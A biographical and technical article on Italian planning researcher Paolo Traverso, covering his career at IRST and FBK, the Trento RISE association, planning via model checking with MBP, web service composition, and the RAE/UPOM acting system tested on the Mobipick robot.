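# Paolo Traverso: planning researcher and research director in Trento

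## From engineering graduate to director of FBK's ICT centre, 1985–2020

Paolo Traverso is an Italian computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a private non-profit research foundation in Trento, northern Italy. He joined its predecessor in 1989, directed its Center for Information and Communication Technology (the ICT centre) until the end of 2020, and has been FBK's Director of Strategic Planning since January 2021. According to his profile on FBK's main website, he has written more than a hundred scientific publications and, with Malik Ghallab and Dana Nau, three textbooks. His main subject is automated planning, and much of his early research used model checking, a technique from a neighbouring field, for planning.

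Automated planning is the branch of AI in which a program uses a model of available actions to work out how to reach a goal. For example, a lift can shut its doors, open them, go up a floor or go down a floor, and it may move only when the doors are shut. If the lift is at the ground floor with its doors open and a passenger wants to go to the third, a planner finds the sequence shut, up, up, up, open. The program derives this sequence from the description of each action, without anyone having written it in advance, and would derive another for a different passenger.

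Model checking is an automatic method that checks whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a stated property. For the lift, the property might be that the car never moves with its doors open. A tester would try only some journeys, whereas a model checker covers them all and, if the property fails, returns the steps that lead to the failure. The difficulty is the number of cases. A lift with ten floors, doors open or shut, a motor on or off and ten call buttons has 10 × 2 × 2 × 2¹⁰ = 40,960 possible states, and ten more buttons inside the car raise the figure to almost 42 million. Symbolic model checking handles such numbers by using logical formulas that each represent a large set of states, so the program need not list the states one at a time. Cimatti, Antonelli and colleagues describe it in *AI for Industry at FBK* as an efficient way to generate proofs of correctness automatically,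 and count it among the core strengths of FBK's current formal methods group.

### IRST, ITC and FBK

Three institutions with a shared history appear in the records of Traverso's career. The Istituto Trentino di Cultura (ITC) was a public body of the local government in Trento. The Istituto per la Ricerca Scientifica e Tecnologica (IRST) was its institute for science and technology, which is why older papers often carry the name ITC-irst. In 2007 ITC was succeeded by FBK, a private foundation. FBK's ICT centre continued IRST's work and for years kept the old name in its own, as "FBK ICT Irst".

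According to Traverso's CV, FBK's *Europass Curriculum Vitae*, IRST was founded in 1986 and was the first institute in Italy to work entirely on AI. One of its early projects was a robot, MAIA, whose Italian name means "advanced model of artificial intelligence". A 2018 article linked from *Paolo Traverso*, a profile on FBK's magazine site, traces several of FBK's main lines of research back to that robot: speech recognition, natural language analysis and planning.

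### Consultant, then logician

Traverso graduated in electronic engineering from the University of Genoa in 1985, with full marks and honours. His CV lists no later degree. In March 1985 he joined the advanced technologies department at the Milan office of Andersen, a consulting firm, and stayed until April 1989.

At Andersen, Traverso trained at the firm's school in Chicago and programmed for Rinascente Sistemi Informativi in Milan. He worked in Andersen's AI department in Chicago in the first half of 1986, and with the AI group of the computer maker Olivetti in Ivrea, near Turin, from July 1986 to October 1987. He then spent a year as project manager at an Andersen laboratory in London. His last assignments for the firm were an automated factory at Erba, near Como, and an information system for the municipality of Sasso Marconi, outside Bologna. He had spent close to two years on commercial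 AI when he became a researcher at IRST in 1989.

Within months he was abroad again. His CV at FBK lists him as a visiting researcher in Alan Bundy's group, in the Department of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, from November 1989 to June 1990. The group worked on automated deduction, in which programs prove theorems, and Traverso's topics there included proof planning. A theorem prover that tries every rule of logic at every step soon has too many possibilities to search, so proof planning gives it larger steps. Researchers describe each common pattern of proof, such as an induction, by the conditions under which it applies and the result it produces, and the program looks for a chain of patterns that leads to the theorem. Planning programs describe actions in the same way, by a condition and an effect, so the step from proving theorems to planning actions was shorter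 than it may look.

At IRST he and Fausto Giunchiglia took up the related question of how a program can reason about its own reasoning. FBK's *Paolo Traverso* (2025) lists their joint papers, including *A System for Multi-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (1994), *Program Tactics and Logic Tactics* (1996) and, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, *A Metatheory of a Mechanized Object Theory* (1996).

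The titles use terms from logic. An object theory is the logic in which a program proves theorems, for example about numbers. A metatheory is a second logic whose statements are about the first, such as "this rule applies to that formula" or "these steps add up to a proof". The object theory is "mechanized" if it exists as running code. A tactic is a recipe that combines many small proof steps, and it can fail when one of the steps doesn't apply. Once a tactic is written as an expression in a logic, a program can examine it, and perhaps prove something about it, instead of simply running it. The general term for this ability is computational reflection, which Traverso used in the title of another 1996 paper, *Computational Reflection via Mechanized Logical Deduction*, written with Alessandro Cimatti.

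Traverso began publishing journal papers on planning in 1994 with *MRG: Building Planners for Real World Complex Applications*, written with Cimatti, Luca Spalazzi, Enrico Giunchiglia and Alessandro Armando. The five of them and P. Pecchiari published *Flexible Planning by Integrating Multilevel Reasoning* in 1995. He also taught as an adjunct professor at Genoa in 1993–94 and at Trento in 1994–95.

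### Proving that railway signals are safe

From 1993 Traverso led industrial projects on safety-critical systems, those whose failure can kill people. Two of the clients were railway companies from the Ansaldo group in Genoa. For Ansaldo Segnalamento Ferroviario, which made signalling equipment, the task was to validate an interlocking automatically.

An interlocking is the system that controls whether a train can take a given route through a station or junction. It holds the points (the movable rails) in position and keeps signals at red until the whole route is free, so that two trains never receive routes that cross. Electromechanical equipment did this job for decades. Software can do it too, but there are far more combinations of points, signals, requests and trains than engineers can test by hand.

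That makes it well suited to model checking. Engineers first model how the interlocking changes from one moment to the next, including which way the points lie, which stretches of track a train occupies and which routes the system has locked. They then state what must never happen, such as the system locking two conflicting routes at once. The checker either confirms that this cannot happen in any state the model can reach or produces a sequence of requests and train movements that leads to it, which the engineers can replay to fix the fault. In 1998 the journal *Formal Aspects of Computing* published a study of this kind, *Formal Verification of a Railway Interlocking System Using Model Checking*, by Traverso and five co-authors, including Cimatti and Fausto Giunchiglia.

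The other Ansaldo company, Ansaldo Trasporti, wanted help with the design and validation of a radio block centre, the equipment that sends high-speed trains radio instructions on how far they may go. In Pittsburgh, Union Switch and Signal commissioned work on run-time verification, in which a separate checker inspects what a program does while it runs. This is a more modest aim than proving that the program will always be right. Traverso and Piergiorgio Bertoli published two papers in this area in 2000, *Mechanized Result Verification: an Industrial Application* and *Design Verification of a Safety-Critical Embedded Verifier*. As the second title suggests, the checker itself also has to be verified.

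Alenia Avionica, an aircraft electronics company in Turin, was another client. Its project concerned ways to build safety analysis into the design process. The CV lists all these projects under 1993–1996, but the same entry also includes a project from the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme, which began in 2007, so the dates evidently apply to his post and not to every project.

Railways have remained customers for this kind of research in Trento. Cimatti and colleagues describe a recent series of FBK projects in which railway experts use formal reasoning and AI to design and test digital replacements for electromechanical interlockings. FBK is also working on the control system of a driverless train that would inspect high-speed lines.

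### Head of a division, and the move to FBK

In 1996 Traverso became head of an IRST research unit for software development and validation, with 10 to 15 researchers. He then led the Automated Reasoning Systems division from November 1999 to December 2006. (His profile on FBK's magazine site gives 1995 and 2000 as the starting years for these jobs.) The division worked on machine learning, data analysis and software engineering as well as deduction and planning. It grew from about 30 people to about 80. According to his CV, it grew because its scientific results won competitive grants and industrial contracts, which paid for more staff.

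Traverso did most of his work on planning by model checking, which later won him and his co-authors a prize, while he was head of the unit and then of the division. He also taught a doctoral course on planning and scheduling at Trento in 2003–04 and helped organise the 2006 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence at Riva del Garda.

In January 2007 Traverso joined the "Building Team", a committee that ITC's governing board had appointed to plan and start the transition from ITC to FBK. According to FBK, the committee had to define a research and innovation strategy for the new foundation, set out its scientific organisation and choose the researchers who would lead its groups. Its members therefore had a say in the shape of the centre that Traverso later directed.

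### The ICT centre

Sources give different dates for when he took over. His CV gives March 2008, while both of FBK's profiles give 2007, the year the foundation began. March 2008 is the better date for the formal appointment, because only the CV gives months, and it also lists his work on the Building Team as ending that month. He may well have been in charge in practice before then.

As director he answered to FBK's governing board and its scientific committee. He was responsible for the strategic and scientific plan, the yearly activities and the internal organisation. He also drew up the budget, about €15 million a year in direct costs, which the board had to approve.

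FBK's web pages give different figures for how many people Traverso led. His CV there lists more than 250, with an average of 90 researchers (15 of them senior scientists with their own groups), 60 project managers and developers, and 100 doctoral students. FBK's magazine site gives about 350, and its main site more than 400. All three counts include doctoral students, so students alone cannot explain the gap. The figures may refer to different years, or some may include visitors and associates that others leave out, but none of them is dated. The CV's figure deserves the most trust because it is the only one with a breakdown.

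Without the missing years, these figures don't show whether the centre grew between 2008 and 2020, as the division had before it. Both the figures and the description of the centre as one of the most widely recognised in its field come from FBK itself.

The centre's industrial partners included Boeing, Fiat Chrysler, eBay, the telephone company TIM, the oil and gas contractor Saipem and Italy's state printing works and mint. Traverso was responsible for the strategic plan for 2018–2021, which grouped the centre's work under a few uses of AI, including city life and public services, health, and manufacturing in which people and machines work together. Its goals also included stronger international ties and a doctoral programme that FBK would run with leading universities.

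In 2015 Traverso and three colleagues published a paper on a digital platform to help children get around town on their own. In January 2019 FBK reported an agreement with the city of Ferrara on smart-city projects, and later that year it publicised AGRIOT, a project to save water in farming. Traverso also promoted applied AI in public, co-chairing a panel on digital manufacturing in March 2017 whose conclusions went to the G20 ministers.

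### The European bid and Trento RISE

For several of his years as director, Traverso had a second large job. The European Institute of Innovation and Technology (EIT) is a European Union body that funds partnerships between universities, research centres and companies. Its digital technology partnership, EIT ICT Labs (later EIT Digital), worked through national "nodes". Italy did not have a node, and from January 2009 Traverso led the proposal for one. The core partners were FBK, the University of Trento, Telecom Italia and the software company Engineering. A wider group included Italy's National Research Council, the technical universities of Milan and Turin, and the chip maker STMicroelectronics.

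He and his partners presented the bid in Frankfurt in June 2011. The general assembly of EIT ICT Labs approved it in September, and the Italian node opened in January 2012.

Locally, this work was carried out through Trento RISE, an association between FBK and the University of Trento that Traverso directed. The fullest account from outside the two institutions is *Indicazioni in merito a Trento Rise* (2015), a resolution by the Provincia autonoma di Trento, the provincial government and the association's main funder. According to the resolution, the association was originally meant to make Trento a leading centre for digital research and advanced training, bring researchers and local companies together, and meet the requirements of EIT ICT Labs membership. The province first promised €20 million for 2011–2015, then raised the sum to €76 million after Trento became the Italian node.

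Traverso organised the association into three units, for education, research policy and business. The business unit ran pre-commercial procurement, in which a public authority pays companies to develop something it needs and cannot yet buy. The unit also tried to create new companies, and its best-known effort was TechPeaks, which called itself a "people accelerator". TechPeaks invited applications from would-be founders, rather than from young companies as an ordinary start-up accelerator does. According to the CV, it drew several young entrepreneurs to Trentino, the province around Trento. The province confirms that Trento RISE gave space to start-ups that came out of the call.

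Traverso left on 19 June 2014. The CV records a voluntary resignation without giving a reason. The magazine-site profile lists him as director only from 2011 to 2013, but outside evidence supports the CV's dates of December 2010 to June 2014. The province dates the association's founding to the end of 2010, and the university's website reported in August 2014 that Marco Tomasi was interim director (UniTrento, 2014).

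The association did not last long after he left. In July 2014 the province cut its funding to €60 million and limited its spending and activities. In May 2015 the province and the two founding members decided to wind up Trento RISE and pass the useful parts of its work to a new body.

The Provincia autonoma di Trento credited Trento RISE with bringing the territory €30.8 million in outside funding in 2012–2014 and with keeping Trento's place among the seven European nodes. But it also found that the administration had not always followed the principles of public budgeting, and that the association had spread into many activities, often in competition with other research bodies in the province. An advisory board that Trento RISE itself appointed in April 2013 had raised similar points, so the problems began while Traverso was director. The resolution does not mention him, however, and it attributes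 part of the trouble to the arrangement itself: once the association had become the Italian node and had a large budget, it took on work that properly belonged to the province, the university or FBK. Its successor was to be a "facilitator" and do no research of its own.

The European node continued after the association ended. From February 2017 to February 2019 Traverso sat on the governing board of EIT Digital Italy, the foundation that by then ran the node, and chaired its strategy committee. Companies such as IBM, Siemens and Ericsson had seats on the committee alongside the universities and research centres. The node kept its main site in Trento and had a second one in Milan.

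### The end of the directorship

In the spring of 2020, Traverso served on the Italian government's task force on the use of data against Covid-19. His directorship ended on 31 December 2020. FBK announced six new research centres with its new statute, which came into force the next day. Much of the ICT centre's work continues under other names. FBK's present Center for Digital Industry has separate units for planning, formal methods, computer vision and machine translation, which were all among the ICT centre's subjects.

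## Planning when actions can go wrong: the work with Cimatti and Pistore

Model checking came into Traverso's planning research from the railway projects. If a model checker is asked to confirm that the passenger in the lift can never reach the third floor, it returns a counterexample, "shut, up, up, up, open", which is also a plan for getting there. From 1997 Traverso and his colleagues at IRST built planners on this connection, and they soon applied them to planning with actions whose outcome the planner cannot predict, which was then still an open problem.

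Alessandro Cimatti, who had already written with Traverso on programs that reason about proofs, co-wrote most of the early papers. Marco Roveri joined them in 1998. According to his University of Trento profile, Roveri took a master's degree in Genoa in 1997 and a doctorate in Milan in 2001, worked in ITC's automated reasoning division and is now an associate professor at Trento. Marco Pistore, who had posts at both the university and IRST, worked with Traverso on more complicated goals from about 2001 and then on web services. All four, with Piergiorgio Bertoli, wrote the 2003 description of the Model Based Planner (MBP), the program that came out of this work.

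The first version of MBP dates from 1997. In *Planning via Model Checking*, Cimatti, Giunchiglia and Traverso (1997) started from AR, a formal language for describing actions. AR can express an action with several possible results, as well as indirect effects, such as a lamp going dark because someone has unplugged the extension lead. Their procedure always terminates, either with an optimal plan or with the answer that no plan exists. The second answer is useful because a planner without this guarantee may search until it runs out of time, leaving its user unsure whether a plan exists.

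Two Giunchiglias, Fausto and Enrico, were authors on the paper. ICAPS, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, lists all four authors as winners of its Influential Paper Award for 2008. The award goes to papers at least ten years old, so it reflects the idea's later influence on other researchers.

### Why a fixed sequence fails

Suppose a traveller stands in front of a shut door, in state s0, and wants to reach a goal g on the other side. There are three ways to start:

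- "Push" opens the door, which gives state s1, or leaves it shut. From s1, "cross" reaches the goal.
- "Jump" reaches the goal or lands the traveller in a ditch, d, which has no exit.
- "Detour" leads to a path, s2, from which "walk" always reaches the goal.

This is a nondeterministic domain, in which one action can have several outcomes and the planner cannot choose among them. An ordinary plan might be the list "push, cross", which fails if the door stays shut because "cross" is then impossible. Writing "push" ten times doesn't fix the plan, since all ten pushes may fail, and if the third one works, the remaining seven make no sense.

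The traveller needs a policy, a table that lists the action to take in each state. "In s0 push; in s1 cross" is a two-line policy. It works however many pushes fail, because the traveller looks at the door after each one.

Some fixed sequences of actions, such as "detour, walk", reach the goal despite uncertainty. Searching for them is called conformant planning, and Cimatti and Roveri (2000) gave an algorithm for it in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*. Conformant planning suits a machine with no sensors, but such a sequence may not exist when the right action depends on what has just happened.

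### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Policies offer different levels of guarantee about reaching the goal. In *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) defined three levels, gave an algorithm for each and proved the algorithms correct and complete. An algorithm is correct if every plan it returns provides the intended guarantee, and complete if it finds such a plan whenever one exists.

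A weak plan reaches the goal on at least one possible execution, while a strong plan reaches it on every execution. A strong cyclic plan may revisit the same states, but the goal stays reachable from every state the plan can lead to, so retrying eventually succeeds if outcomes are fair.

| Policy | Weak | Strong cyclic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In s0 jump | yes | no | no |
| In s0 push; in s1 cross | yes | yes | no |
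| In s0 detour; in s2 walk | yes | yes | yes |

The algorithm for strong plans works backwards from the goal. R(s,a) is the set of states that may result from action a in state s, so R(s0, push) = {s0, s1} and R(s0, jump) = {g, d}. The algorithm keeps a set of solved states, which at first holds only the goal. At each step, it adds the pair (s,a) to the policy if s is unsolved and R(s,a) is non-empty and contains only solved states. State s then counts as solved.

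In the example, the first step adds (s1, cross) and (s2, walk), because both actions can lead only to g. The solved set is now {g, s1, s2}. The second step adds (s0, detour), because its only outcome is s2. It excludes "push", because one of its outcomes is s0, which is still unsolved, and "jump", because of the ditch. The start is now solved, so the policy is strong. The policy also includes an action for s1, a state the detour never visits, which would help if someone else opened the door.

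The condition that R(s,a) be non-empty is needed to exclude impossible actions. "Cross" is impossible while the door is shut, so R(s0, cross) is the empty set, which is a subset of every set. Without the condition, the program would count s0 as solved in the first step and assign it the action "cross", even though the door is shut.

The method adds states to the solved set in order of how many steps they need in the worst case. States s1 and s2 need one step, and s0 needs two. Nebel and Mattmüller (2013), in *AI Planning*, call this number the backward distance, and every action in the finished plan reduces it by at least one. This is why the method can return optimal plans. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso had already claimed this property for their procedure in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*.

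Without the detour, the first step still solves s1, but nothing can then solve s0, because "push" may lead back to s0 and "jump" may lead to d. The set of solved states stops growing before it includes s0, the start, which proves that no strong plan exists. A planner that offered only strong plans would fail here, but a strong cyclic plan does exist. To find it, the program can start with every available pair and remove the bad ones. It removes (s0, jump), which may lead to the ditch, where the policy has no action. It keeps (s0, push) and (s1, cross), because the goal can still be reached from both states.

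Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso built this order of preference into the planner they described in *Automatic OBDD-Based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains* (1998). It returns a guaranteed plan if there is one and otherwise a trial-and-error strategy, such as trying to pick up a block until it works. The strategy assumes that if the loop has a chance to end, it eventually will. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (1999), which Traverso co-wrote, expressed the idea in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens always, eventually or never.

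The assumption does not require probabilities. If each push opened the door half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 1 in 1,024, but a door that opened once in a million pushes would also satisfy the definition. The definition therefore puts no limit on how long a strong cyclic plan may take. When each attempt costs money or wears out a machine, knowing only that a plan is strong cyclic is a poor guide to whether it is any good.

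### Handling many states at once

A problem with five states can be drawn by hand, but for larger ones MBP relies on symbolic model checking and stores each set of states as a binary decision diagram (BDD). This is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the states, in which identical parts appear only once. For a control panel with 40 switches, the set of all states in which the first switch is on has about 550 billion members, but its BDD contains only the question of whether the first switch is on.

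Union and intersection of sets become operations on these graphs, and so does the backward step. If R(s,a,s′) means that a may lead from s to s′, the qualifying pairs are those that satisfy

∃s′ R(s,a,s′) ∧ ∀s′ (R(s,a,s′) → Solved(s′)).

The left half requires the action to have some outcome, and the right half requires every outcome to be solved. The program evaluates this formula for all states and actions together, so a single step may solve billions of states. The resulting policy is itself a BDD, so MBP can store a table with an entry for every solvable state.

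Cimatti and colleagues tested MBP against the leading planners of 2003 and found that it compared well in speed and in the range of problems it could express. These were the developers' own tests, and faster planners have since appeared. But later researchers still sort nondeterministic plans into weak, strong and strong cyclic, and by mid-2026 the academic database Scopus listed 342 citations of the article by Cimatti and colleagues.

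### Hidden states and richer goals

So far the traveller can always see whether the door is open, but a planner often has to work without such information. According to FBK, MBP covers uncertainty about the initial situation, the effects of actions and the state in which an action will be carried out.

The usual approach is to plan over beliefs, where a belief is the set of states that might be the true one. After a push in the dark, the traveller's belief is {s0, s1}. "Cross" is impossible in s0, so the plan first needs an action that yields information, such as feeling for the door. Since a BDD represents a set of states, it can represent a belief directly. Traverso's *publication list* (2025) includes a 2006 journal article on strong planning of this kind, written with Bertoli, Cimatti and Roveri.

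Partial observability makes planning much harder. The lift with 40,960 states has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶⁰ possible sets of states, a number with more than 12,000 digits. BDDs help with many such problems but cannot remove the difficulty in general. In 2018 ICAPS honoured a proof that nondeterminism and partial observability together make planning "2-EXPTIME-complete", so in the worst case the time needed grows like 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the problem.

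A goal can specify more than a state to reach. A user may want a robot to stay out of a room throughout, or to visit two rooms in turn for as long as it runs. Pistore and Traverso (2001), in *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-Deterministic Domains*, pointed out that a plan in a non-deterministic domain has many possible executions, and that it may be possible to enforce one requirement on all of them but another only on some. If the door might never open, for example, the user can still ask that the traveller stay out of the ditch on every execution and reach the goal on at least one. Plans for such goals may also need memory. A robot that patrols two rooms by way of a corridor must turn left on one pass and right on the next, although the corridor looks the same both times, so a table that assigns an action to each state is not enough.

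Temporal requirements of this sort also arise before any software exists, when its future users and owners are still working out what they need from one another. *Model Checking Early Requirements Specifications in Tropos*, by Fuxman, Pistore, Traverso and colleagues, presents a language for that stage. The language describes actors, their goals and how they depend on each other, and adds temporal conditions so that a model checker can look for contradictions. Traverso's CV at FBK records an honourable mention for the paper in 2011, in the most-influential-paper award of the IEEE requirements engineering conference. The date fits the award's rule of honouring a paper the conference published ten years earlier, which is explained in the University of Zurich's *Martin Glinz receives the Most Influential Paper Award at RE’17* (2017).

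### Web services as a planning problem

In the early 2000s companies were beginning to offer web services, programs that other companies' software could call over the internet. Selling a book online might require a shop's service and a bank's, and a programmer had to write the code that coordinated them. Traverso and Pistore proposed having a planner generate this code instead. Traverso moved into the field, serving as general chair of the international conference on service-oriented computing in 2004 and as a programme chair in 2005.

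In the planning problem, each service is a nondeterministic process. The coordinating program sends messages but cannot control the replies, since the shop may or may not have the book and the bank may accept or refuse the card. The problem is also partially observable, because the program can observe only the messages the services send, not their internal workings. The goal might be that the customer both pays and gets the book or, failing that, that neither happens. The planner then synthesises a program that asks the shop to reserve the book, sends the payment to the bank and cancels the reservation if the bank refuses.

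In *Automated Composition of Web Services by Planning in Asynchronous Domains* (2005), Pistore, Traverso and Bertoli also dealt with deadlock. Web services run at their own speed and messages may wait in a queue, so the shop might wait for the payment before it confirms the order while the bank waits for the confirmation before it takes the payment. The planner takes descriptions in BPEL4WS, an industrial language for business processes, and produces a controller that provably never deadlocks and that satisfies goals with temporal conditions and preferences.

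ICAPS gave the paper an honourable mention in its 2017 Influential Paper Award. The committee singled out the attention it had received outside planning, in web services, formal methods, business processes and software architecture.

The group developed these ideas further in ASTRO, a set of tools for composing, verifying and monitoring web services. Monitoring matters because even a correctly designed composition depends on outside services that may not behave as described. In 2007 Annapaola Marconi, Pistore, P. Poccianti and Traverso applied the method to services from Amazon and the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena in *Automated Web Service Composition at Work: the Amazon/MPS Case Study*. A fuller account of the theory followed in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2010. The Amazon/MPS study is evidence that the method can handle services that weren't designed for it, but not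 that businesses went on to use it.

### Limits, and the planners that followed

BDDs delay the explosion in the number of states but do not prevent it. Their size depends on the problem and on the order in which they test the variables, and for some problems every order produces a large BDD. For example, a BDD that checks whether two 20-digit binary numbers are equal has 62 nodes if it compares them digit by digit. If it tests all the digits of the first number before any of the second, it has more than three million, because it needs a separate branch for every possible value of the first number.

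Traverso, Ugur Kuter, Dana Nau and Pistore developed a planner, published in 2005, that was meant to reduce the search. It combined symbolic model checking with hierarchical task networks, which use recipes for breaking a large task into smaller ones. The recipes rule out parts of the search, but people have to write them.

Other researchers gave up the backward search. Many of their planners first simplify the problem by treating the outcome of each action as a choice, then pass it to a fast ordinary planner. For the traveller without a detour, this produces the plan "push, cross". The program then finds an action for the outcome it ignored, in which the door stays shut, and continues until every outcome has an action. It considers only states that its own plan might lead to, whereas the backward method solves every state it can, including those the traveller will never reach.

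MBP has long been out of date for finding strong cyclic plans quickly, because later planners are much faster. *Simple and Fast Strong Cyclic Planning for Fully-Observable Nondeterministic Planning Problems* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2011) reported a planner that outperformed both MBP and Gamer, another BDD-based planner. PRP, which Christian Muise, Sheila McIlraith and Christopher Beck introduced in 2012, also identifies which facts about a state matter to the plan and ignores the rest, so one line of the policy can cover many states. ICAPS gave the PRP paper its Influential Paper Award in 2022 and described its techniques as up to several orders of magnitude faster than earlier approaches.

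BDDs turned out to work very well for a related problem, finding an optimal plan when actions are predictable. Planners that used them took the top three places in that part of the 2014 International Planning Competition. Researchers also still study and teach the problem that Traverso and his colleagues defined. Sardiña (2025) taught it as half of the course *AI Classical and Non-deterministic Planning*, with the 2004 textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso on the reading list. Pulkit Verma's dissertation, which ICAPS honoured in 2025, uses nondeterministic planning to work out what a black-box AI system can do.

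Faster algorithms do not remove the other limit, which is that PRP, like MBP, needs a complete model of the actions. If someone locks the traveller's door, a push can no longer open it, but a planner with the old model will still output "push". The proof that the plan is strong cyclic still holds under that model, but the model no longer describes the door. With web services, the published process descriptions can serve as the model, which may be why the method suited them. A robot in an unfamiliar house has no such descriptions, and Traverso later worked on ways for it to learn a model from data.

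## From planning to acting and learning: the work with Ghallab and Nau

Even a correct model of a door leaves out most of what a robot must do to open one: find the handle, grip it, turn it and notice if nothing moves. Traverso worked on this gap between planning and acting with Malik Ghallab and Dana Nau. According to the biographies on the *Automated Planning and Acting* website, Ghallab specialises in AI and robotics, and has directed the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse and been chief technology officer of INRIA, France's national computer science institute. Nau is an emeritus professor at the University of Maryland. He helped develop the 2005 planner that used recipes to break up tasks, and in 2009 he, Kuter, Pistore and Traverso published a journal article on the approach. Richer recipes became central to the later work on acting.

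Ghallab, Nau and Traverso have written three textbooks together, each broader in scope than the last. *Automated Planning: Theory and Practice* (2004) covers how to find a plan from a given model of the actions. According to the foreword of its successor, *Automated Planning and Acting* (2016), it was the field's first comprehensive textbook and still the only one more than ten years later. The 2016 book adds what a machine must do to carry out a plan, and distinguishes the models suited to planning from those suited to acting. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025) adds ways for the machine to improve its models and decisions with experience. In its preface, Traverso gives special thanks to Luciano Serafini of FBK for his contributions to the chapter on learning deterministic domains, where each action has one predictable outcome.

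### The actor's view

Between the first two books, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) argued for the change in a position paper, *The Actor's View of Automated Planning and Acting*. By an actor they meant any system that acts on its surroundings, whether a robot or a program. They wrote that the purpose of planning is to guide action, but that most researchers had treated it as a search for a path through a map of states. In their view, researchers had worked more on making search faster than on making models predict better, and the usual lists of preconditions and effects were often too abstract to help an actor. Researchers had developed "many planners, but very few actors", which the three considered one of the main reasons planning programs had found relatively little practical use.

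Their first principle was that an actor should organise its decisions in a hierarchy, refining each large task into smaller ones until it reaches commands the machine can execute. Their second was that it should keep planning while it acts. A delivery robot, for example, doesn't need to decide how to grip the last parcel before it reaches the first door. A year later, in *Blended Planning and Acting*, Nau, Ghallab and Traverso added that acting is more than alternating between planning and execution, and that research on acting needed a formal definition.

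The claim about practical use is a judgement. The position paper also offers a more forgiving explanation of the field's habits, which is that planning is easy to state mathematically, while acting is much harder to formalise. Outside planning research, robotics engineers had long written programs that act in response to events, in systems such as PRS, on which Traverso and his colleagues modelled their own. Those programs mostly had no way to look ahead before choosing an action.

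### Two models of one door

An action model for opening a door may take two lines. The precondition is that the robot is beside a closed door, and the effect is that the door is open. A planner can chain such models quickly, but this one doesn't cover what to do if the door opens towards the robot or swings shut behind it.

An operational model is closer to a program. To open a door, the robot takes hold of the handle, turns it and pushes. If the door doesn't move, the robot pulls. If the door springs back, the robot has to hold it open, or call another robot if its arm is already carrying something. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar problem as a test, in which several robots move objects between rooms without knowing in advance which doors have springs. Traverso, Ghallab and Nau were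 co-authors, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in 2021.

Their system stores operational models as refinement methods. Each method has a task, a condition under which it applies and a body, which can contain commands, smaller tasks, loops and if-then choices. The system uses the same methods to plan and to act. Most robots have separate descriptions for the planner and for the software that carries out its plans, and engineers find it hard to verify that the two agree.

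### How RAE and UPOM work together

The acting part of the system is RAE, the Refinement Acting Engine. Suppose it has the task of moving a box to the next room:

1. RAE observes the current state and finds the methods whose conditions hold, say "go alone" and "go with a helper".
2. It selects one and runs the body line by line. If a line is a command, such as turning the handle, RAE sends it to the robot and attends to other tasks until the command ends.
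3. If a line is a smaller task, such as opening the door, RAE selects a method for it in the same way and completes it before moving on.
4. If a command fails, RAE records that the method has failed, observes the world again and selects another. If no untried method applies, the larger task's method fails too, and RAE looks for another way to do that task.

The last step differs from backtracking in a search, where a program returns to an earlier state. A robot that has dropped the box can't do that, so it must choose among the methods that apply with the box on the floor.

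Without a planner, RAE takes the first applicable method in an order the programmer set. *Integrating Acting, Planning and Learning in Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020), by Patra and colleagues, introduced UPOM, a planner intended to make a better choice. The paper received an honourable mention in the ICAPS 2020 award for outstanding student papers, according to FBK's publication list.

UPOM runs RAE's own methods in simulation. At each command, it randomly draws one of the possible outcomes according to estimated probabilities. It scores each simulated run, or rollout, and gives RAE the method with the best average score. The score can measure success (1 if the run succeeds, 0 if it fails) or efficiency (1 divided by the total cost, or 0 if the run fails).

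The best method can depend on which of the two scores is used. Suppose half the doors have springs. Going alone costs 4 and works only at ordinary doors, while going with a helper costs 10 and always works. Going alone has the higher expected efficiency (½ × ¼ = 0.125, against 0.1), but it fails half the time.

UPOM also has to divide its rollouts between the methods. It tries each one once and then picks the method m with the highest value of

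Q(m) + C √(ln N / N(m)).

Here Q(m) is the average score of m so far, N(m) is the number of rollouts that have used it, N is the total for the task, and a higher constant C makes UPOM explore more. Suppose C is 1 and a rollout scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. If "alone" has worked in one of its two rollouts, its value is about 1.57. If "helper" has worked in all eight of its rollouts, its value is about 1.54. UPOM therefore tries "alone" again, because two rollouts are little evidence. Patra and colleagues proved that the choice converges on the best method as the number of rollouts grows, provided each simulation runs to its end and nothing except the actor changes the world.

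### Tests in simulation and on a robot

Patra and colleagues tested the system in five simulated settings, including search and rescue, a warehouse and the rooms with spring doors. They generated 50 problems for each setting and ran each problem 50 times, for a total of 12,500 runs per planner configuration. Just five rollouts per decision made RAE clearly more efficient and sharply reduced its retries. The success rate rose more gradually, and using more than 250 rollouts made no significant difference. UPOM improved the success rate with 95% confidence in two settings and 85% confidence in two more. In the warehouse the rate fell slightly, apparently because simultaneous tasks interfered with one another.

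The researchers also trained neural networks on data from UPOM's planning. A learned estimate let UPOM cut simulations short, which reduced its computing time by about 88%, and UPOM still made RAE more efficient in four of the settings. The samples are large, but the researchers compared UPOM mainly with RAE running alone and with their own earlier planner, because they knew of no other planner that worked with operational models.

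In *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* (2025), Lima, Vinci and colleagues put RAE and UPOM on a physical robot for the first time. The team included Traverso, Ghallab and Nau, along with researchers from the German AI centre DFKI and Osnabrück University. Their robot, Mobipick, has a mobile base and an arm with a camera. It had to find four objects on two tables and carry them to a third. UPOM ran 100 rollouts for each decision, which took about a second. The team ran each of six trials once.

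| Trial | Objects delivered | Utility | Acting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box available for carrying | 4 of 4 | 47.45 | 500 s |
| No box | 4 of 4 | 32.09 | 549 s |
| Objects far apart | 2 of 4 | 27.69 | 359 s |
| Arm failure | 3 of 4 | 27.49 | 396 s |
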